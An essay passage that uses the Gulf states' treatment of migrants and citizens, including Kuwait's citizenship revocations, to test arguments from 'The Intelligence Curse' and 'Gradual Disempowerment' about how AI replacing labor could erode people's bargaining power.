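The Gulf's treatment of migrants complicates the first step of Drago and Laine's argument in *The Intelligence Curse*, which traces citizens' bargaining power to their leaders' need for them in the economy and the military. David Duvenaud, a coauthor of *Gradual Disempowerment*, similarly told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries "because they've needed us". But Gulf economies need migrants' labor more than citizens', yet migrants have far fewer rights, and it is citizens who receive the public salaries and free health care.

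Employers in Kuwait need drivers, but they can replace almost any driver with another from abroad. People gain leverage from their work only if they are hard to replace or can collectively refuse to work, and the sponsorship system makes both difficult. A person can therefore be useful to an economy and still have little influence over how the state treats them. This is compatible with the argument about AI, because cheap machines would make nearly everyone as replaceable as a Gulf migrant.

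If AI replaced labor, people's claim to income would determine whether they lived like Gulf citizens or like Gulf migrants. Someone whose government shared its AI revenue with citizens would resemble a Kuwaiti clerk, with a reasonable living and little say over whether it continued. Someone with only labor to sell would resemble a migrant whose job had disappeared. In the Gulf, that migrant would have to leave, and his relatives at home would lose the money he sent. Irwin and colleagues expect AI income to concentrate in the few rich countries that have the chips and the leading companies. If they are right, most of the world's people may be closer to the migrant's position than to the clerk's.

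The clerk's position is also insecure, because it depends on the state still recognizing him as a citizen. Duvenaud predicts that people who live on a fixed pool of government payments will treat each other as rivals, since whatever one group receives is lost to the rest. Each group would then have a reason to argue that others deserve less. Some Kuwaitis accused naturalized Bedouins of taking the country's wealth, and more than 70,000 people have since lost their citizenship. But Kuwait's rulers have justified the revocations by citing fraud and ancestry, not cost, so the campaign only partly supports his prediction.
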